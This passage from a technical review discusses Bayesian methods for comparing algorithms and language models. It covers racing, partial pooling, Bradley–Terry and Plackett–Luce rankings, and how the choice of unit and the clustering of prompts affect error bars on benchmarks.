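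An analyst can make joint statements about several algorithms without using mean ranks. The random weights are assigned to the data sets, so the analyst can use the same draw of weights to calculate the signed-rank test's θ for all ten pairs of the algorithms A to E. This preserves the dependence between the comparisons, and C, D and E cannot affect the result for A and B.

### Racing

Benavoli and colleagues also applied their test to racing, a way of finding the best algorithm among many candidates without running all of them on every data set. The analyst starts with all the candidates, tests them after each new batch of data sets and drops those that are clearly worse. If 40 of 50 candidates drop out after ten data sets, a race over 30 data sets takes 700 runs instead of 1,500. In Benavoli and colleagues' simulations, the DP procedure was competitive in how accurately and quickly it identified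 the best algorithm.

Wurth, Stegherr and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Optimal Anytime Algorithms via Bayesian Racing*, designed a race for optimisation algorithms, which search for better and better solutions as they run. Some improve quickly and then stall, while others start slowly and end up ahead. The procedure, PolarBear, works as follows:

1. Run the remaining candidates on a batch of new problems and rank them at several points in time.
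2. Update the posterior for each candidate's probability of winning.
3. Drop a candidate if another one is better at every point in time with a posterior probability of at least, say, 0.95.
4. Stop when, for every remaining pair and every point in time, one candidate is better or the two are equivalent with that probability.

Joint probabilities matter in the third step because checking each point separately could eliminate a candidate too soon. For example, a rival might have a 0.95 probability of being better early on and the same probability of being better later, but only a 0.90 probability of being better throughout.

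Wurth and colleagues write that stopping a race early makes the posterior wider but causes no bias. This is true of the posterior for given data, but frequent checks increase the number of wrong eliminations. If two candidates are equally good, the prior on the probability that the first one wins is uniform, and a check follows every problem, four wins in a row give a posterior probability of 0.97. One of the two therefore has a 12.5% chance of being eliminated within four problems. With a threshold of 0.99, an elimination takes at least six problems, and the chance of one by then is 3%. Losing one of two equals does no harm in a search for one good algorithm, but publishing a claim that the eliminated candidate was worse requires stronger evidence.

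### Corrections, pooling and the ROPE

If ten independent tests each have a 5% risk of a false rejection, the risk of at least one false rejection is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Corrections such as Bonferroni's lower this risk but make real differences harder to detect. Many Bayesians consider these corrections unnecessary.

The best-known argument comes from Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*. They doubt that true effects are ever exactly zero, so they worry less about false rejections than about sign errors, where the analyst names the wrong winner. Their remedy is partial pooling, which applies the hierarchical model's shrinkage to all the effects being compared. For two effects measured with the same standard error σ_y, pooling multiplies the z-score of their difference by

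1/√(1 + σ_y²/σ_θ²),

where σ_θ is the standard deviation of the true effects. If σ_θ equals σ_y, a z-score of 2.5 shrinks to 1.8 and is no longer significant. If σ_θ is three times as large, it only shrinks to 2.4. A Bonferroni correction would be equally strict in both cases.

Gelman and colleagues tested this with simulations based on a study of exam coaching in eight schools, which allows 28 pairwise comparisons. The true effects varied little compared with the noise. Without pooling or a correction, 47% of the simulations produced at least one significant difference, and only 63% of all significant differences had the right sign. With pooling, these figures were 5% and 89%. When they doubled the spread of the true effects, 3% of comparisons were significant with pooling and 12% without. The significant differences had the right sign 96% of the time with pooling and 86% without. The simulated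 effects followed a normal distribution, as the model assumes, so the conditions favoured pooling.

Neither the pairwise DP tests nor the hierarchical model of Corani and colleagues pools algorithms. The hierarchical model pools the data sets within one comparison but analyses each pair of algorithms separately. In their 2017 tutorial, Benavoli and colleagues mention the proposal of Gelman and colleagues but rely on the ROPE instead to limit false alarms. They add that a Bonferroni correction would not have changed their results, because all their significant p-values were below 0.005.

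Wainer finds the ROPE insufficient for this purpose, and a calculation supports this finding when differences between data sets are large. Suppose five algorithms are equally good, their scores are normally distributed with equal variances, and the ROPE is too narrow to have much effect. With a flat prior and the 0.95 rule, the probability of falsely declaring a winner in at least one of the ten pairs is about 47%.

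Wurth and colleagues reply that computing more posterior probabilities does not make any of them less valid, and that the joint posterior gives the probability of at least one error. Both points hold if the prior is correct. A flat prior for each pair implies that large differences between algorithms are common, and the 47% shows the result when they are not. Pooling addresses this by estimating from the data how much the algorithms differ.

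However, pooling unavoidably makes each comparison depend on the other algorithms again, because the model uses them to estimate how large differences usually are. If a researcher adds several very weak baselines, the estimated spread between algorithms rises and the model shrinks the differences between the strong ones less.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Wainer's alternative adapts a model for ranking players in a tournament. Each data set is a match between every pair of algorithms. Algorithm i has an ability βᵢ, and the probability that it beats algorithm j on a data set is

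P(i beats j) = exp(βᵢ) / (exp(βᵢ) + exp(βⱼ)).

The number of wins for each pair follows a binomial distribution with this probability. The abilities have a normal prior with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and σ has a log-normal prior with parameters 0 and 0.5. Estimating σ from the data provides the partial pooling that the DP tests lack. Six alternative priors on σ made no important difference. Fitting the model takes about a second on a laptop.

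Wainer places the ROPE on the probability of winning, so two algorithms are equivalent if this probability lies between 0.45 and 0.55. He calls these limits somewhat arbitrary, but they apply to any performance measure, including errors in dollars, which cannot be averaged across data sets. The model handles missing results by leaving out the affected matches, which is convenient but means that an algorithm is not penalized for crashing on difficult data sets.

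The basic model doesn't allow for ties, so Wainer splits them evenly between the two algorithms and rounds up. Three ties become two wins for each side, so 20 data sets count as 21. He also tried Roger Davidson's extension, which adds a parameter for ties, but it reproduced the data poorly. In comparisons of five algorithms on 100 data sets, the extension's 95% intervals contained only 56% of the observed results, compared with 99% when he split the ties.

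These are some of the results for his example with 20 data sets. XGBoost and LightGBM are both gradient boosting programs.

| Pair | Wins, ties split | Mean probability that the first wins | Probability that the first is better | Probability of equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, LightGBM | 10–11 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| XGBoost, support vector machine | 12–9 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.37 |
| XGBoost, linear discriminant analysis | 15–6 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
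| Linear discriminant analysis, decision tree | 14–7 | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.05 |
| XGBoost, decision tree | 19–2 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Because each algorithm has a single ability, the odds for A over B and for B over C determine the odds for A over C. The odds are 2.6 to 1 for XGBoost over linear discriminant analysis and 1.9 to 1 for linear discriminant analysis over the tree. Multiplying them gives 5 to 1 for XGBoost over the tree, or a probability of 0.83, although XGBoost won 90% of their matches. XGBoost also has a slightly higher estimated ability than LightGBM, despite losing to it 10–11, because it did better against the others.

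The model thus combines direct and indirect evidence, which is useful if abilities explain the results, but otherwise it has the same flaw as the mean-ranks test. When every algorithm runs on every data set, an algorithm's mean rank is one more than its average number of wins per data set, and the number of wins determines the order of the estimated abilities. In the example with A to E, a maximum-likelihood fit gives B a probability of about 0.86 of beating A, although each beat the other ten times. The model also cannot represent a cycle. If A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, all equally often, the three estimated abilities are equal.

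Wainer checked how much the choice of algorithms affects the results by fitting the model to 16 algorithms and then to only three of them. The mean probabilities of winning hardly changed, with half of the changes between −0.02 and +0.03. But he was surprised that the probability that one algorithm was better than another tended to be higher with all 16.

One likely cause is that the model treats all the matches as independent. Five algorithms on 20 data sets give 200 matches, but an algorithm that happens to do badly on one data set loses several matches at once. Wurth and colleagues make this objection to using Bradley–Terry models for full rankings. With 16 algorithms, each plays 15 matches per data set, so the model counts the same chance result up to 15 times.

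The findings of equivalence support the same conclusion. If two algorithms split their matches evenly, a uniform prior and their direct results alone would require about 380 data sets to put 95% of the posterior between 0.45 and 0.55. With 132 data sets, the probability of equivalence could not exceed about 0.75. Yet when Wainer's model compared 16 algorithms on 132 data sets, it found pairs that were equivalent with a probability of at least 0.95.

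This also casts doubt on Wainer's conclusion that his model is more powerful than the usual tests. He made ten random comparisons of five algorithms on 20 data sets, which gave 100 pairs of algorithms. The model found differences in 40 pairs that Demšar's procedure missed, and in 21 that corrected pairwise signed-rank tests missed. Wainer counted a difference when the probability that one algorithm was better reached 0.95, which corresponds to an uncorrected one-sided test. His experiments used real algorithms, so they cannot show how often the model finds a difference when none exists.

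His check on new data sets is weaker evidence against the model than it seems. He concluded that the model's 90% intervals for the probability of winning were too narrow because they contained only 39% to 44% of the win rates observed later in the small comparisons. But each observed rate came from just ten new data sets, so its standard error was about 0.14. Even perfectly calibrated intervals about 0.2 wide, like those in his example, would have contained only about 46% of such rates.

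### Disagreement with the DP signed-rank test

Wainer also compared his model's probability that one algorithm is better than another with that from the DP signed-rank test without a ROPE. The correlation was only 0.37 to 0.55, depending on the numbers of algorithms and data sets. He did not know how to interpret the disagreement or whether it mattered.

Much of the disagreement between the Bradley–Terry model and the DP test probably arises because the Bradley–Terry model ignores the size of a win. Linear discriminant analysis beat the decision tree on 13 of 20 data sets, lost on six and tied on one. The Bradley–Terry model gives a probability of 0.99 that it is better, while the DP test gives only 0.80. The tree won by 26, 19 and 18 points on three of the data sets, and its largest loss was 12 points. On average, the tree was half a point more accurate, so the better choice depends on whether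 the user cares about frequent wins or average accuracy.

Indirect evidence accounts for another part. With a uniform prior, the direct results of 13 wins and six losses give a probability of only 0.94 that linear discriminant analysis wins more often than not. The increase from 0.94 to 0.99 comes mainly from comparisons with the other three algorithms.

### The Plackett–Luce model

The Plackett–Luce model describes the whole ranking on a data set instead of separate matches, which avoids counting each pair as an independent result. Every algorithm has a positive weight, and the weights add up to one. The model fills first place by a random draw in which each algorithm's chance equals its weight, then draws second place from the remaining algorithms in proportion to their weights, and so on. The probability of a complete ranking is

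P(σ₁, σ₂, …, σₖ) = Πᵢ w(σᵢ) / (w(σᵢ) + … + w(σₖ)),

where σᵢ is the algorithm in place i. If A, B and C have weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the ranking A, B, C has probability 0.5 · 0.3/(0.3 + 0.2) = 0.3. An algorithm's weight is its probability of coming first, and A beats B with probability 0.5/(0.5 + 0.3), the same formula as in the Bradley–Terry model.

Calvo, Shir and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian performance analysis for black-box optimization benchmarking*, gave the weights a Dirichlet prior and used the model to compare 11 optimisation algorithms on 23 problems. On one problem, they ranked the algorithms in each of 11 runs by how quickly each algorithm reached a target. A simple random local search had an estimated probability of 0.426 of being the fastest, with a 90% credible interval from 0.272 to 0.585. The estimate for a greedy method that changes one bit at a time in a fixed order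 was 0.03. On another problem, they repeated the analysis with priors that favoured the best or the worst algorithms, and the results barely changed even with only 11 runs.

Each weight reflects an algorithm's place in the whole order, not only how often it comes first, so an algorithm that always comes second receives a substantial weight. Calvo and colleagues found that algorithms that never won still had a positive probability of winning, which they attributed to the model rather than the prior.

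Analysts also have to decide what counts as one ranking. For a group of 11 easy problems, Calvo and colleagues analyzed the results twice, once with all 121 runs and once with the median run on each problem. Using all the runs gave much narrower intervals, which are too narrow for predictions about new problems because 11 runs on one problem provide little information about any other. The intervals from the median runs reflect the actual number of problems.

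Wurth and colleagues use the same model for racing. They replace a tie with all possible orderings of the tied algorithms, giving each ordering an equal share of the weight. They also use Wainer's ROPE from 0.45 to 0.55, but with a different order of precedence. If it is almost certain that one algorithm beats another 53% of the time, they call the first one better, while Wainer calls the two equivalent.

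They chose the model mainly because its probability of A beating B depends only on the weights of A and B. They conclude that adding or removing algorithms does not change what the data imply about a pair. This holds for the formula, but it holds for the estimates only if the model is exactly right. In the five-algorithm example, a maximum-likelihood fit gives B a probability of about 0.79 of beating A. That is closer to the true share of one half than the Bradley–Terry estimate, but including C, D and E still gives B a clear lead when A and B are actually tied.

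*Bradley-Terry Rankings for Recommender Systems Across Dataset Taxonomies* (2026) also applies Bradley–Terry and Plackett–Luce models to recommender algorithms, ranked on each data set by a performance measure. Calvo and colleagues point out that such rankings show how likely an algorithm is to be the best, but not how much better it is than the runner-up.

Wurth and colleagues defend the use of rankings, which discard the size of the differences between algorithms. If one optimiser reaches a value of 47.3 and another 52.1, their ranking is clear, but the meaning of the 4.8 difference depends on how hard the problem is, which is usually unknown. Rescaling each problem to run from 0 to 1 requires the best possible value, and if the analyst estimates it from the results, adding one algorithm can change all the earlier scores. This argument is strong for optimisation problems with unrelated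 scales but weaker for classification, where a loss of 20 percentage points of accuracy means 20 more errors per hundred cases on any data set. A ranking treats that loss the same as a loss of a tenth of a point.

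## Bayesian comparison of language models on benchmarks

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. In the comparison of nbc and aode, each data set supplied one average difference, and the data sets were the sample. The analyst has more choices with benchmark results, because a language model may answer the same question differently each time and because questions come in groups. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute, describes results as nested, with repeated answers belonging to questions, questions to subdomains, and subdomains to domains such as reasoning or coding.

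### The choice of unit

The posterior's meaning depends on which of these levels the analyst treats as the independent draws:

| Unit | What "A is better than B" means |
|---|---|
| Repeated answer, with the questions fixed | A would score higher if both took this benchmark again and again |
| Question | A would score higher on new questions of the same kind |
| Task | A would score higher on new tasks of the same kind |
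| Whole benchmark | A would score higher on new benchmarks |

Suppose that both models answer M questions N times each. The variance of the average score difference is then

τ²/M + v/(MN),

where τ² is the variance of the true difference from question to question, and v is the variance between repeats of the same question. A claim about this benchmark involves only the second term. A claim about new questions involves both, and extra repeats do nothing to the first.

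In an earlier example, predictor A alone was right on seven questions and B alone on three, which gave a probability of 0.89 that A is better. If both answer the same ten questions five times and get the same result each time, the repeats add no information about other questions. An analyst who treats the 50 results as 50 separate data sets gets 35 wins to 15, a posterior half as wide, and a probability of 0.998. Even if the repeated differences on a question had a correlation of only 0.5, the 50 results would carry no more information than about 17 independent ones. Averaging the repeats for each question first, as the signed-rank test does with cross-validation folds, avoids this mistake.

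The same problem arises with human raters. *LearnLM* (2024), a study of a version of Google's Gemini for tutoring, used hierarchical regressions to avoid overstating certainty, because each participant tried each system several times.

Changing the unit of analysis does not make benchmark questions representative of real use. Siska, Marazopoulou and colleagues, in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, argue that test prompts are generally not a random sample of any real use, and that the distribution of interest varies by use. A user who knows roughly what mix of questions to expect can estimate the difference between models for each category and weight the categories to match that mix.

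### Tasks as the unit

The unit of analysis in the SELU benchmark is the task. Peña and Herbold fine-tuned 22 open models on software engineering texts for tasks such as deciding whether an issue report describes a bug. They also prompted two commercial models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and trained two simple baselines. They compared every pair across 20 tasks with the DP signed-rank test, using the 0.95 rule and a ROPE scaled by effect size, and sorted the models into four tiers.

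The test most clearly separated models whose mean scores were far apart. It distinguished most fine-tuned models, which scored at least 0.709, from those that scored 0.625 or below, but it did not separate the top two tiers. GPT-2 xl, which had the highest mean score (0.755), had a probability above 0.90 of outperforming most models in the second tier, but only 0.53 to 0.71 for four of them. Peña and Herbold therefore drew the border between these tiers by judgment. A text classifier built on XGBoost outperformed the two prompted commercial models with probabilities of at least 0.69, many of them above 0.95. Both commercial models are long out of date, so this result is little evidence about prompting today.

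Peña and Herbold are only partly right to attribute the undecided results to the large variation of scores across tasks. The test uses paired differences, so a task that is hard for both models does not add noise. The variation matters mainly because it widens the ROPE, which depends on the standard deviation of the scores. There are also fewer than 20 independent tasks, since two involve labeling the same 956 requirements and three involve classifying code comments from one source.

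In *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (September 2026), Drechsel and Herbold used the same software, Autorank, to compare methods for finding features, which are directions in a language model's internal state that correspond to a concept such as gender. They scored each method on how well its feature detects the concept and on how strongly changing the feature alters the model's predictions. Each observation was one model on one task, so the ten models gave 100 observations on the ten tasks that contrast two classes and 150 on all 15 tasks. The comparisons used a ROPE of 0.01, a threshold of 0.95, and 50,000 posterior samples each.

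CAA, a method based on activations, was strongest for detection. Three methods based on gradients were best at changing predictions on the two-class contrasts, but the test was inconclusive about how they compared with each other. When the features separated one class from everything else, CGA, one of the three, was clearly the strongest.

Drechsel and Herbold rightly avoided treating individual examples as independent observations, but the model–task pairs are not independent either. A method that suits the gender task in one model probably suits it in another, so 150 pairs may carry little more information than 15 tasks, and the posterior is too narrow for a claim about new tasks. An analyst could allow for this by drawing one random weight for each task and one for each model, then weighting each pair by their product. The ROPE also means different things on the two scales. A difference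 of 0.01 is small for a detection score that runs up to 1, but it is a fifth of one method's average effect on predictions, which was 0.05.

### Error bars on small benchmarks

When the unit of analysis is a question, most published error bars rely on the central limit theorem. The 95% interval for an accuracy p on N questions is p ± 1.96·√(p(1 − p)/N). Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that this method fails on benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions, which are increasingly common because expert questions are expensive to write.

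The normal-approximation interval fails most clearly when a model answers all of 20 questions correctly, because it then runs from 100% to 100%. A uniform prior on the accuracy gives a Beta(21, 1) posterior, whose central 95% interval runs from 84% to 99.9%. Wilson's score interval, a frequentist method from 1927, runs from 84% to 100%.

Bowyer and colleagues simulated 80,000 sets of results with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions and counted how often each interval contained the true accuracy. Even with 100 questions, the standard 95% interval, which relies on a normal approximation, contained it only 92.5% of the time. The ordinary bootstrap also fell short of its stated level, while the Bayesian and Wilson intervals were close to theirs. The simulation favoured the Bayesian interval because it drew the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the interval used as a prior. Wilson's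 interval does not use a prior, so the results are evidence against the normal approximation rather than for Bayesian methods in particular. Bowyer and colleagues agree that the Bayesian and Wilson intervals do equally well in this simple case.

They see a stronger case for Bayesian methods when several questions share a text, as in reading comprehension. The standard frequentist correction adds the covariances within each group of questions to the variance, but in their simulations its intervals were also too narrow on small benchmarks.

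### A Dirichlet prior for each question

In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) model the repeated answers to each question as an alternative to pass@k, a popular measure of the probability that at least one of k attempts is right. They sort answers into K categories, such as wrong, partly right and right, and give category k a weight wₖ. Each question has its own unknown category probabilities, with a Dirichlet(1, …, 1) prior. Because the categories are fixed in advance, this prior is an ordinary Dirichlet distribution rather than a Dirichlet process.

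If question q received n_qk answers in category k out of N, the expected probability of that category is

p_qk = (n_qk + 1)/(N + K).

The posterior mean μ of the benchmark score averages Σₖ wₖ·p_qk over the M questions, and its variance is

σ² = 1/(M²(N + K + 1)) · Σ_q [ Σₖ wₖ²·p_qk − (Σₖ wₖ·p_qk)² ].

Suppose a model answers three questions four times each and is right 4, 2 and 0 times. With two categories, the expected probabilities of a right answer are 5/6, 3/6 and 1/6, so μ is 0.50 and σ is 0.09. This σ covers only the randomness of repeated answers to these three questions. For a claim about new questions, the standard error is 0.29, calculated from the spread between the three success rates.

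The uniform prior can distort the results when N, the number of trials per question, is small. Placing a separate uniform prior on each of 1,000 questions implies, before any data, that the model's average accuracy is almost certainly between 48% and 52%, because the independent uncertainties average out. If the model then answers every question correctly once, the formula gives an average of 67% with a σ of less than one point. Hariri and colleagues used 80 trials per question, enough that the prior hardly matters.

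They ranked 11 models on four mathematics contests and measured how many trials it took for the ranking to match the one from all 80 trials. On HMMT 2025, this took 44 trials on average with the posterior mean and about 70 with the best version of pass@k. On BrUMO 2025, the figures were 27 and 49, respectively. On AIME 2025, rankings by the posterior mean did not always settle within 80 trials.

This advantage does not come from the Bayesian model, because with a uniform prior the posterior mean always ranks models in the same order as plain average accuracy, as Hariri and colleagues prove. Average accuracy also defined the final ranking that every method had to match, which puts pass@k at a disadvantage because it measures something else. A model that always solves the same half of the questions and one that solves every question half the time have the same average accuracy, but their pass@2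 values are 0.50 and 0.75. The posterior adds a measure of uncertainty that needs no simulation and can handle partial credit.

### The rule against overlapping intervals

Hariri and colleagues advise against declaring a winner when two credible intervals overlap. This rule is much stricter than requiring a 0.95 probability that the leader is better. If both posteriors are normal with standard deviation σ, the 95% intervals separate only when the means differ by more than 3.92σ. The difference has a standard deviation of √2·σ, so at that point the leader is better with probability 0.997. A threshold of 0.95 would require a lead of only 2.33σ. If σ is two points, the two rules require leads of 7.8 and 4.7 points.

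Hariri and colleagues also give the direct calculation and use it for their rankings. It divides the difference in means by √(σ² + σ′²). In one of their simulations, two models had true accuracies of 60.8% and 62.1%. Reaching a probability of 0.95 took about 199 trials per question, while the overlap rule would need about 570.

The rankings give neighbouring models the same rank when they differ by less than the threshold. A chain of such ties can give the first and last models the same rank even when they clearly differ.

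Luettgau and colleagues suggest inferring that two models are equivalent when their intervals overlap fully. This mistakenly treats a lack of evidence for a difference as evidence of equality. Two models that each answer 5 of 10 questions correctly have identical intervals, from 23% to 77%, but under uniform priors the probability that their true accuracies differ by more than ten percentage points is about 0.6. Claiming equivalence requires the posterior of the difference in accuracy and a margin below which a difference is considered negligible.

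### Models that tie on average

An average can hide large differences on individual questions. In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o mini (A) and GPT-4.1 nano (B), on the 80 opening prompts of MT-Bench, where a judge picks the better of two responses. They generated 50 pairs of responses per prompt and gave each prompt its own Beta posterior for the probability that the judge prefers A's response.

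On average, the judge preferred A about half the time. But its probability of preferring A was above 0.75 on 23 prompts, its probability of preferring B was above 0.75 on about 20 others, and neither model won consistently on the remaining 37 or so. Someone choosing between the models should look at which prompts are in each group.

The DP sign test would need careful reading here. If we count the 37 prompts as equivalent, it gives a probability of about 0.97 for equivalence, because that group is the largest. But most prompts have a clear favourite, with shares of 0.29 for A, 0.25 for B and 0.46 for neither.

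The number of prompts above a threshold follows a Poisson-binomial distribution, which Lacoste and colleagues used to count probable wins. The analysis by Kher and colleagues has the same limitation as that work. It assumes a fixed set of 80 independent prompts, so the posterior describes only those prompts, not new ones.

They also argue that a single run overstates reliability. On GAIA, a test of web research, a single run passed 17 of 27 questions, but the most probable number of questions with a pass rate above 0.9 was 6. These numbers measure different things, since a question with a pass rate of 0.6 will usually pass in a single run but isn't among the 6. It is fairer to compare the single run's 63% with the estimated average pass rate of 54%.

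Separate posteriors allow the next prompt to be chosen by how much its answer should reduce the remaining uncertainty. On MT-Bench, this adaptive selection needed less than half as many responses as going through the prompts in turn. On JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, it saved no responses at the chosen threshold of 0.95, because the model refused nearly all the requests almost every time. In a simulated comparison of two systems, with one response for every two prompts, adaptive selection identified the better system in 84% of runs, compared with 73% for going through the prompts in turn.

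### Related prompts

Kher and colleagues treat prompts as independent, but many benchmarks contain near-copies. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, converted prompts into vectors that represent their meaning and found signs of clustering in all 15 benchmarks or subsets they examined. Their model works as follows:

1. Draw a number of clusters from a prior that covers everything from one cluster to one per prompt.
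2. Group the prompts with the most similar vectors into that many clusters.
3. Give all prompts in a cluster the same success probability, with a uniform prior.
4. Weight each number of clusters by how well it explains the answers, and average the success probabilities with equal weight per cluster.

They tested it on four collections of attacks against two older open models, with 25 answers per prompt. Using one set of vectors, the clustering model reduced the error in predicting results on held-out prompts by 4% to 73% relative to models without clusters. These are the estimated success rates for one type of attack, with intervals in brackets:

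| Method | Mamba-2.8B | Pythia-2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| All answers pooled | 0.31 (0.31–0.31) | 0.20 (0.20–0.21) |
| Each prompt as one observation | 0.31 (0.22–0.40) | 0.21 (0.13–0.28) |
| Clusters found by the model | 0.26 (0.24–0.28) | 0.24 (0.24–0.24) |
| Clusters labelled by people | 0.20 (0.20–0.20) | 0.23 (0.23–0.24) |

The first two rows show the effect of counting repeated answers as independent. The published interval for Mamba is too narrow even under that assumption. With 25 answers per prompt, full pooling should give an interval at least as wide as 0.29 to 0.33, if these are 95% intervals. The last two rows show how much the weighting matters. Mamba looks ten points more vulnerable when every prompt counts equally, two points more with the model's clusters, and three points less with the human clusters.

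Llewellyn and colleagues want to correct overconfidence, but their intervals are narrower than those that treat each prompt as one observation. They should be wider, because clustering leaves fewer independent prompts. They are probably too narrow because the model averages over the clusters in the benchmark and omits the uncertainty about which other clusters the benchmark could have included, the equivalent of τ²/M. The model improves the estimate for this collection of attacks, but its intervals should not be used for new kinds of attack.

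### Hierarchical models of answers

HiBayES handles several levels at once with a regression for right and wrong answers. In a simple version, the probability p that a model answers a question correctly satisfies

ln(p/(1 − p)) = overall level + effect of the model + effect of the domain + effect of the question.

The effects at each level share a common distribution, which shrinks uncertain estimates as in the hierarchical model of Corani and colleagues. The shared distribution also avoids the problem with separate uniform priors, because when a language model answers nearly everything correctly, the expected accuracy on every question rises. The UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* software applies such hierarchical models to logs from Inspect, a tool for running evaluations.

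Luettgau and colleagues consider safety decisions, where a developer may promise to act once a model scores above, say, 25% on a dangerous task, even though a score of 24.9% is hardly safer than 25.1%. Instead of a yes-or-no result, a posterior gives the probability that the model's true rate is above the cut-off. Under a uniform prior, 30 right answers out of 100 give a probability of 0.88 that the true rate is above 25%. Someone still has to decide what probability is high enough to require action.

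Their comparison with t-tests is too harsh, because they claim that conventional methods do not quantify the uncertainty of estimates, which confidence intervals do. The cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole groups of questions, is a more serious alternative to the hierarchical model. In a follow-up study, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, the hierarchical model's estimates of how much reasoning effort helps were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than the cluster bootstrap's. This counts in favour of the model when data are scarce, but stability alone does not prove accuracy, because a strong prior also makes estimates stable.

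### A Dirichlet process over questions

When answers are scored right or wrong, a Dirichlet process over questions usually reproduces the ordinary paired interval. Suppose that on 100 questions, model A alone is right on 12 and model B alone on 5. The average difference is 7 points with a standard error of 4.1, so the 95% interval runs from −1 to 15. The Bayesian bootstrap gives the same mean with a standard deviation of 4.0 points. It gives a probability of 0.962 that A is better, close to the 0.957 obtained as one minus the one-sided p-value.

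The Bayesian bootstrap does not solve the small-benchmark problem. If a model answers all 20 questions correctly, every draw of weights gives an accuracy of 100%, so the interval has zero width, as it does with the normal approximation. A Beta or Dirichlet prior that allows for outcomes not yet seen is a better choice in this case.

The standard DP tests can mislead when applied to scores on individual questions, because they apply the ROPE to each difference and not to the average. The difference between two models' scores on a question is −1, 0 or 1, so a ROPE of 0.01 contains only ties. Suppose that on 1,000 questions, model A alone is right on 60, model B alone is right on 20, and they tie on the rest. A leads by 4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 5.7. The mean difference exceeds one point with a probability above 0.99, but both the sign test and the signed-rank test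 would give practical equivalence a probability of nearly 1, because almost all questions are ties.

A DP is more useful when the quantity of interest is not a simple average. The F1 score, for example, combines two kinds of error over the whole benchmark, so a single question has no F1 score. The analyst can draw one set of weights for the questions, calculate both models' weighted F1 scores, and record the difference. The same draws can give the share of prompts on which one model costs twice as much to run, or the probability that A beats both B and C. If questions share a text, the analyst can weight the texts instead. The ordinary bootstrap can do most of this, but its results are not posterior probabilities.

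*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) presents evalstats, a package that uses frequentist intervals. The paper acknowledges that Bayesian methods suit small samples and that practitioners already tend to read confidence intervals as posterior probabilities, but it leaves a Bayesian version for future work.
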